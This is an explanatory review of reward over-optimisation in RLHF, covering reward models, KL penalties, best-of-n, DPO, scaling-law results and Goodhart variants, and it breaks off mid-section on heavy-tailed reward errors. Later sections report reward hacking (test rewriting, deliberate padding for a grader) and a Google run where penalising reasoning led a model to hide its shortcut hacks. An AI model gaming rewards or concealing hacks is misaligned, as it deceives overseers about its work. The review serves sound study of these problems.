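# Reward over-optimisation in RLHF and what diverse annotator pools can do about it

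## How a language model is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators, usually paid workers, compare pairs of responses. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score any response. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all trained with some version of it.

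The reward model's score is a prediction of what annotators would like, and it can be wrong. If the language model is optimised too strongly for this score, the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Some have proposed recruiting a more varied group of annotators and preserving their disagreements instead of averaging them away. Whether this can work depends on where in the process the errors arise.

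### From a comparison to a score

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it further to imitate answers that people have written. The result is the base policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution over all possible responses to each prompt.

Training a model to imitate written answers has limits. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that good written answers are expensive and that tone or politeness is hard to capture in a single correct answer to copy. It is much easier to say which of two answers is better.

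One example comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source because political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice make up one data point.

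The reward model is typically a pre-trained language model whose final layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. To connect those numbers to choices, they assume the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[reward(A) − reward(B)]))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, a two-point lead to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Fitting the reward model adjusts its parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Each pass over the South African example raises the Ramaphosa answer's score and lowers the Zuma answer's, by smaller amounts as the lead grows.

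The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. The formula also uses one reward function for all annotators. If 73% of them choose response A over the alternative, A's best-fitting reward is about one point higher, whether every annotator is unsure or a firm majority disagrees with a firm minority. Liu and colleagues warn that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the rewards.

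The winning answer was correct, but it was also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences. The label doesn't record which of these qualities the annotator cared about. The reward model has to infer that from other comparisons, and it may well end up rewarding length.

### From a score to a new policy

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the policy produces a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. The score that the policy is trained to increase is called the proxy reward.

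With nothing to hold it back, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and they measure the movement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance:

KL distance = average of ln[policy(y) / base policy(y)], over responses y drawn from the new policy

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is zero when the two are identical. It is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the base policy gives a certain response one time in five and the trained policy always gives it, the divergence is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats.

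Training then aims for the highest average value of reward − (1/λ) × KL distance. The number λ is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which most of the theory of over-optimisation builds on:

optimal policy(y) = base policy(y) × exp(λ × reward(y)) / Z

The formula multiplies the probability each response had before by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales using Z, the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one.

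Suppose the base policy has only two possible responses to the question about South Africa. It gives just a name 80% of the time and a longer answer with a caveat 20% of the time. The reward model scores the longer answer one point higher.

| Optimisation strength (λ) | Probability of the longer answer | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 97% | 1.45 |
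| 10 | 99.98% | 1.61 |

The odds between the two answers start at one to four, and each unit of λ multiplies them by e, about 2.7. The proxy reward is the formula's only measure of quality. If the longer answer's one-point lead is a mistake, for example because that answer names the wrong person, the same table shows how quickly training makes the policy wrong. Real training only approximates the formula, but it shifts the policy in the same direction.

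A reward model can also improve output without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In the example, best-of-4 returns the longer answer 59% of the time and best-of-16 returns it 97% of the time. When there are many possible responses and no ties in score, the KL distance between best-of-n and the base policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so experimenters can plot best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same axis. Raising n is also a simple way to observe over-optimisation because, as Liu and colleagues note, a larger n makes it easier to find a response that exploits the reward model's errors.

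### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It inverts the optimal-policy formula. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal (1/λ) × ln[policy(y) / base policy(y)], plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences in reward, so the constant cancels. In the table's λ = 2 row, the log-ratio is 1.18 for the longer answer and −0.82 for the bare name. The difference is 2, and dividing it by λ gives the longer answer's one-point lead in reward.

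Developers can therefore replace the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with these log-ratios and fit the policy directly to the annotators' choices. This method is popular largely because it is ordinary supervised training, with no sampling loop or scoring model to run.

DPO still seems open to proxy gaming, although some accounts present it as avoiding the problem entirely because no proxy is left. The reward is still there, expressed through the policy's own probabilities, and DPO still assumes that one number per response explains everyone's choices. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, puts DPO alongside reinforcement learning as a source of strong optimisation pressure.

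### Where the reward comes from in 2026

Human preferences are now one source of reward among several. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes how training changed. It had three stages in 2022, and by 2024 it had more stages and also used checkable rewards. Large-scale reinforcement learning was central in 2025, and in 2026 developers were training many specialist models and merging them back into one. A program assigns a checkable reward by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code.

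*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, October 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind. NVIDIA trains the larger model, Super, with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from checkable rewards and human feedback. It also trains specialist "teacher" models, including one for alignment, and distils their abilities into the final model. It trains the smaller model, Lightning, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, but not human feedback.

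An earlier NVIDIA report, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), gives more detail on the preference stage. The data combine the preference dataset HelpSteer3, some synthetic safety examples, and part of a public collection of user votes between chatbot answers. The reward model, itself a large language model, compares every pair of responses the policy generates for a prompt. The developers also adjust the reward for length and add a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality, presumably because an unadjusted preference reward tends to favour long ones.

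Anthropic also still pays people for comparisons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company gives to crowd workers, and describes post-training as aimed at the values in a written constitution.

Where no program can check the answer and human labels cost too much, developers use AI feedback, in which another language model does the annotator's job. This model often works from a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model judges a response against explicit criteria and the results are combined into one number. Lambert says that modern training relies heavily on such graders in domains where a program cannot check the answer. Even the use of DPO no longer implies that humans supplied the preferences. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026)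 applies it to responses that the developers sorted by whether the final answer was correct.

All of these substitutes have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that with a weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the score from a reference panel levelled off. Checkable rewards are less noisy but narrow. A test on the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Such rewards are also of little use for judging tone, helpfulness or tact, so Liu and colleagues treat them as a complement to human feedback. The choice of annotators therefore shapes only part of a 2026 model's behaviour, the part people are most likely to disagree about.

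### Goodhart's law and two gaps

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as Wang and colleagues word it. Before training, the proxy reward is often a decent measure, since responses that score higher are better on average, but training the language model to raise its score makes the reward a target.

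A reward model's average accuracy gives little protection once a policy is optimised against it. A reward model might score 999 responses in 1,000 correctly and wildly overrate the last one. That error hardly matters for a response picked at random, but it determines which response scores highest. Optimisation searches for top-scoring responses, so it finds overrated ones far more often than random selection would. The optimised policy may also produce kinds of text that were rare or absent in the annotators' comparisons, which used responses from earlier policies. Liu and colleagues give repetitive, overly wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical results.

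Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy reward so far that true quality stalls or falls. True quality is hard to observe, so experimenters often substitute a "gold reward", usually the score from a larger reward model that also supplied the preference labels in place of people. In these experiments, quality tends to rise at first and then fall. "Reward hacking" is a broader term for exploiting flaws in a reward, such as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it is meant to pass.

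The proxy can differ from true quality for two reasons. First, the reward model predicts the labels imperfectly, because it was trained on a limited number of comparisons, fits some of them badly, and has to extrapolate to everything else. Second, the labels imperfectly reflect what people want, or would endorse if they thought about it. An annotator in a hurry may prefer a confident answer without checking it, and a group of annotators with similar backgrounds may like a style that most users find grating.

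A rough way to distinguish reward model errors from problems with the labels is to show a response that scores too well to the original annotators under the original conditions. If they reject it, the reward model has mispredicted their judgement. If they approve, the prediction was right and the problem lies in the labels or the choice of annotators. The policy is trained only on the final score, so optimisation exploits either kind of flaw, and fitting the labels perfectly would fix only the reward model's errors.

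Annotator diversity is mainly meant to narrow the second gap. Recruiting different people does little for a reward model that fails to capture the preferences in its existing labels, although more varied comparisons might help somewhat. How much diversity helps with the second gap depends largely on what is wrong with the labels. Careless errors tend to cancel out over enough comparisons, whoever makes them, but a bias that most annotators share remains, and a larger pool of similar people only increases the reward model's confidence in it. Where people hold different values, there may be no single correct label, which raises the question of whose judgement annotators are supposed to give.

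An experiment with a gold reward model leaves most of this out. The same model supplies the labels and scores the result, so the labels are correct by construction, apart from any noise the experimenters add, and any failure must come from the first gap.

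## How quality rises and then falls as optimisation increases

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was an early study that used human judges to measure over-optimisation in language models. The OpenAI team trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, optimising them to different degrees against the same reward model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with ones written by the people who had posted. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the reward model kept predicting improvement, but the labellers' approval fell. Eventually the two were negatively correlated, so people tended to like the higher-scoring summaries less.

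Each point on a curve like this requires new human comparisons, so plotting precise curves for many reward models takes a very large number of comparisons. Most later experiments therefore use a gold reward model instead of people.

### A large model in place of the annotators

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement this way in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model produced pairs of responses to ordinary instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They set aside 10% of the labels for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n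 or by PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. On their gold scale, the base policy's average response scores zero, and one unit is one standard deviation.

One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes, with a higher proxy reward of 0.90 but a lower gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. Scores for a single question vary erratically, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

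### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues describe the gold curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL distance, because KL distance grows roughly with the square of how far a policy has moved.

Best-of-n: gain in gold reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and their values differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the improvement stops.

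With α = 1 and β = 0.2, chosen for easy arithmetic, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it equals α²/(4β) = 1.25.

| Responses drawn (n) | KL distance (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

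Best-of-16 captures almost 80% of the available gain. The curve is also flat near its top, so going from 1,400 draws to 60,000 loses less than a tenth of a unit. All of the gain disappears at d = 5, but no developer would draw the 200 billion responses per prompt needed to get there. At least in this example, the compute needed for sampling would stop a developer long before over-optimisation did much damage.

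Reinforcement learning is not slowed in this way. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL distance grows approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run can move far from the initial policy. Their formula for the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance (about 2.7 times), compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and falls to zero by 55 nats.

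Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several shapes to see which described their data. The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula, which they chose after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then tested up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), where it predicted the gold reward well. The reinforcement-learning formula also extrapolated well when they fitted it to the early part of each run, but they had already seen the later part when they chose its shape. It can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

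KL distance is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the base policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement, and for the same deterioration. KL distance includes changes to the policy that have nothing to do with the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with human labellers, who rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally at equal proxy reward, even though the PPO policy was further from the base policy. A limit of, say, 10 nats is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method it applies to.

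### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models allowed more useful optimisation. In the best-of-n runs, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit the results with a fixed α and a β that fell as the proxy grew. Policies trained against small and large proxies therefore improved at a similar rate at first, but the improvement lasted longer with larger proxies.

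More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat guessing, whatever their size. The benefit came from new comparisons rather than extra training steps, since four passes over the same data did not improve the gold reward, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Policy size made surprisingly little difference to over-optimisation, though a more capable model might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner. When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. The result is weak evidence about a 2026 model, because the comparison involved only two sizes, both small by current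 standards, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the KL penalty and found that it made no difference to the gold reward at a given KL distance. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, as early stopping would. It also raised the proxy reward at each distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. They suspected that this result was sensitive to training settings, so it doesn't show that penalties never do more. It does suggest that a penalty is mainly a way of setting the stopping point, which practitioners still have to choose well.

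The reinforcement-learning formula can also be used to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model at the start of each. If α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to d, the total gain rises by β × d × ln k. In the example above, three rounds would add about 1.5 to a gain of 1.36. Those assumptions are generous, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that, in simulations with a gold reward model, over-optimisation shrank from round to round and improvements levelled off after about three rounds.

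### The same pattern in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to query, so the pattern might not have carried over. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which fit the same log-ratios to the labels with different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, at seven values of the optimisation strength λ. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset, on 256 posts the models had not seen.

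With all three methods, win rates rose with KL distance and then fell. In the runs with the weakest constraint, performance often peaked after only 25% of the data, and training on the rest of a single pass made the model worse. The 1-billion model moved furthest from its starting point and deteriorated almost at once. The 6.9-billion model deteriorated less, and under IPO it showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve, but win rates still rose and then fell.

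Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data don't distinguish between the two formulas. *RePO* (2025), which introduces another method of this type, reports that Gao's formula also fits GPT-4 win rates when the average reward margin between the two responses replaces d.

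Rafailov and colleagues give a small example of how DPO can go wrong when annotators disagree. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons of the first two. One annotator prefers the first response and the other prefers the second. The DPO loss is lowest when training treats these two responses equally. It is therefore just as low for a policy that puts nearly all its probability on the third response, which no annotator has seen, as for one that gives the first two 50% each. Real training starts from a sensible base policy and doesn't change it at random, but in their experiments on a small simulated task, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability onto sequences that were absent from the data.

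Wang and colleagues claim that quality is structurally guaranteed to decline eventually whenever training optimises a simplified objective. Khalaf and colleagues support this for best-of-n and similar methods, showing that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of them. But the claim seems too strong for training in general. The largest IPO runs hardly declined over the range that Rafailov and colleagues tested, and a fitted curve is weak evidence of what happens at distances nobody has tried.

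### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the policy is allowed to move, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

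Their argument treats alignment as picking a winner from a crowd. Suppose the gold rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N independent draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. A dataset of M comparisons mentions no more than 2M responses, and only some fraction p of them will be relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response. However cleverly a policy uses the data, then, it can't expect to beat the best of roughly 2pM candidates. The KL limit imposes a separate ceiling of σ√(2K), because a policy that stays close to the base policy can't concentrate on the best responses even if it knows which they are. Together these give:

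gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies that come within a constant factor of this ceiling. While K is smaller than the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, the gain grows with √K, which matches the early, nearly straight part of Gao's best-of-n curve. Once K exceeds that logarithm, further optimisation produces no further gain.

This is a crude picture of a reward model. It treats the quality of each response as unrelated to that of similar responses, while a real reward model is useful because it generalises from one text to similar ones. The fraction p stands in for that generalisation, but nobody can determine it directly from a dataset. The experiment is therefore probably better evidence than the theorem.

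The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the gold reward model and Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A separate 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. Each proxy was trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used for best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. The result recorded for each proxy was the highest gold reward it achieved at any n.

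For the smallest proxy, they fitted four possible curves to ten dataset sizes:

| Peak gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

R² is the share of the variation that a curve explains. The last two curves clearly don't fit the data, but Aouad and colleagues found no significant difference between the first two for this proxy. With the 1.7- and 4-billion proxies and clean labels, their test favours √(log M). For most purposes the choice hardly matters, because both curves imply severe diminishing returns. Going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by less than 3%.

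The pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with reweighting the 8,192 responses by exp(λ × proxy reward), which approximates the optimal-policy formula without any training. R² for the smallest proxy was 0.991. The pattern held with noisy labels too. When they redrew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them, R² for the smallest proxy under best-of-n fell only to 0.951. Plain log M fit slightly better there, at 0.954. Random error on this scale seems not to change the shape of the curve, though reaching the same gain would presumably take more comparisons.

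Two features of the experiment limit what we can infer from the rule about annotator pools. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts and kept 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment doesn't show what a developer gains from asking more people about the same responses. They also picked the best n using the gold reward, so their curve shows what perfect stopping would achieve.

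### When to stop

In theory, K should grow in step with log(pM). Stopping much earlier leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and optimising much further can only exploit the proxy's errors. Under this rule, each doubling of the data justifies about 0.7 (ln 2) more nats. For best-of-n, where KL distance is close to ln n − 1, this means n can grow in proportion to M. A developer who has found that best-of-200 works well with 10,000 comparisons might try best-of-400 with 20,000.

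The rule can't determine the first of those numbers, because that number depends on p and the upper and lower bounds leave the logarithm uncertain by a factor of about two. Finding the peak requires a measure of quality other than the proxy reward, which keeps rising both before and after the peak.

Evidence is mixed on whether a proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts how well it withstands optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their mix of size and data. Rafailov and colleagues found no relationship, among DPO-type models of the same size, between how accurately a model ranked the preference pairs and how well it wrote. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two kinds of reward model that generate a written verdict, one that gives its verdict directly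 and one that writes out reasoning first. The reasoning kind was stronger on static tests but worse as a source of reward in training, where the direct kind led to a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Accuracy may therefore be a fair guide among reward models of the same design, but it looks unreliable for choosing between designs or deciding how long to train.

The remaining option is to check the policy itself at intervals with an independent judge. Rafailov's results suggest that some of those checks should come within the first quarter of the data. The exact stopping point matters less. In the worked example for best-of-n, any n between about 150 and 22,000 gives a gain of at least 1.2, against a maximum of 1.25. Stopping somewhat early loses little quality and saves a great deal of computing, so when in doubt it is better to stop too early than too late.

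### What a gold reward leaves out

All of this assumes that a higher gold reward means a better answer. In the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", so the change appears on the curve as an improvement.

The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. As an example of this gap, they cite an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. They add that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. Gao's gold and proxy models were all versions of GPT-3, so the proxies could match the gold model more closely than they would match human judgement. Aouad and colleagues reduce this worry by using different model families, but they still use a reward model in place of the public.

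A gold model also represents a single judge with one consistent set of preferences. Adding noise, as Aouad and colleagues do, simulates a judge who sometimes makes mistakes, but not a group whose members want different things, or one whose members nearly all share a mistaken taste.

Variation between judges seems to affect over-optimisation. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator of human feedback. They first used GPT-4 with a single prompt as the annotator. It agreed with people 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (66%), yet it gave qualitatively different results from human data, especially on over-optimisation. A judge that matches people on average can therefore still give a misleading picture of what happens under optimisation. They then replaced it with 13 simulated annotators, using different models and prompts, and flipped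 25% of the labels at random. With those changes, the simulator reproduced the over-optimisation they saw with human feedback. They added both kinds of variation together, so one can't tell how much of the effect came from differences between annotators and how much from random noise.

Evidence from human raters remains scarce. The curves from Stiennon and colleagues and from Dubois and colleagues both come from models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer. More recent work tends to use another model as judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses GPT-4o to compare checkpoints because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to track a training run. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, from October 2026, still relies on a learned gold reference.

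Human judgement may also get less reliable as training proceeds. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often pairs of labellers agreed when comparing two summaries from the same model. The labellers agreed 71% of the time for the model trained only on written examples, and 60% of the time (plus or minus about six points) for the one trained with human feedback. The reward model's agreement with labellers fell from 70% to 62%. Presumably the summaries had become more alike in quality, which makes it harder to tell whether further training still helps.

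A quality curve based on human ratings can still miss a fault in the annotators' judgement if the evaluators share it. Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers both to supply the training comparisons and to evaluate the results. They closely monitored whether the labellers agreed with the researchers, because in an earlier OpenAI summarisation project the labellers had rated the model's summaries highly while the researchers thought them fairly poor.

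## Why the proxy and true quality come apart, and what slows it

The most familiar symptom of over-optimisation is excessive length. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) lists length, stock phrasing and style as superficial cues that reward models tend to overweight. A reward model can favour length for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

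*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own goals. The four often occur together, and response length can illustrate all of them.

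### Selecting for noise

Suppose a reward model scored thoroughness by length alone. Some of the base policy's long answers are long because they are thorough, and others because they ramble. Picking the longest answer therefore tends to increase both thoroughness and rambling. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, since selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error.

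Gao and colleagues give a formula for the loss. Let X be a response's true quality and Z the noise, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and both follow bell curves, then among responses with a given proxy reward:

average true quality = average X + (proxy reward − average proxy reward) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the shrinkage factor. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and noise a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances are then 1 and 0.25, so the factor is 0.8, and a response that scores 3 points above the mean is on average 2.4 points above the mean in quality. If the noise standard deviation is 1, the factor is 0.5 and the response is on average 1.5 points better than the mean. If it is 2, the response is only 0.6 points better on average.

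Best-of-n sampling shows what happens as optimisation gets stronger. In this table, quality and noise both have a variance of 1:

| Responses drawn (n) | Winner's average proxy reward | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Half of every gain in the proxy score is noise, so the gap between the proxy score and true quality keeps widening. True quality still rises, because the shrinkage factor is positive and constant at every score. Noise of this kind can slow improvement but can't reverse it. In Gao's experiments the gold reward did fall, so either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or something other than noise caused the fall.

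*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the easiest variant to beat because Bayesian statistics already offers a correction, which is to discount each score for its likely error. If the noise is equally large for every response, the discount leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the ranking when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a score of 4 multiplied by 0.5 becomes 2.0, while a more reliable score of 3 multiplied by 0.8 becomes 2.4.

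Careless labels are one source of this noise, so extra comparisons should bring the factor closer to one.

### Answers unlike any that annotators compared

Quality can fall when length helps only up to a point. Suppose an answer w hundred words long has value w − w²/8, which peaks at 400 words. Suppose also that the annotators have compared only answers of 50 to 200 words, and that the reward model has fitted a straight line to that range.

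| Words | True value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 2.88 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 5.63 |

Between 50 and 200 words, the line is off by at most 0.07 and ranks every pair of lengths correctly, so testing it on held-out comparisons from the same range would reveal no errors. As training makes answers longer, their quality improves up to 400 words and then declines, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

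Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, meaning that a simplified relationship was good enough within the range of the data but fails outside it. They separate it from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. A language model might cross such a boundary when it has no more information to give about a question and begins to repeat itself or make things up.

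*Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It also warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that reward models get worse as the policy changes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they tracked how accurately a proxy judged the policy's own summaries during training. With ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy dropped towards 50%, no better than guessing. Some of the drop might have come from the summaries growing more alike and so harder to rank, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gold reward collapsed over the same period.

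Gao and colleagues attribute the falling part of their curves, governed by the constant β, mostly to extremal Goodhart, and the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and the constant α to regressional Goodhart. This interpretation is plausible but not measured. It fits their finding that β shrank as the proxy reward models got larger, since larger models probably extrapolate better.

### Padding, deliberate or not

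Length can also predict quality without contributing to it. People prefer informative answers, which tend to be longer because they contain more facts, so annotators choose longer answers more often. But padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative.

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. The scores go up, and one test becomes a worse guide to how pupils will do on another. Unlike ordinary noise, this problem comes from an intervention. Choosing the longest of several existing answers still tends to pick an informative one, but training a policy to write longer answers may not make them more informative. Gao and colleagues expect the effects of noise and intervention to look much the same on their curves. A developer could distinguish them more directly by adding empty sentences to an answer and checking whether its proxy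 reward rises.

In the adversarial case, a model would recognise that a grader favours length and deliberately pad its answers. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this. The same assumption is less safe for models in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's statement that it cannot rule out its new model approaching a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which indicates a potential to evade human oversight without further safeguards. This does not show that the model games its reward in training.

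Google also described an accident that followed the same pattern with a different measure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. This also discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report showing that hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions, though not necessarily the extra hacking.

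### When a KL penalty fails

Developers usually rely on a KL penalty to limit all these errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger, which is true of a power law but not a bell curve.

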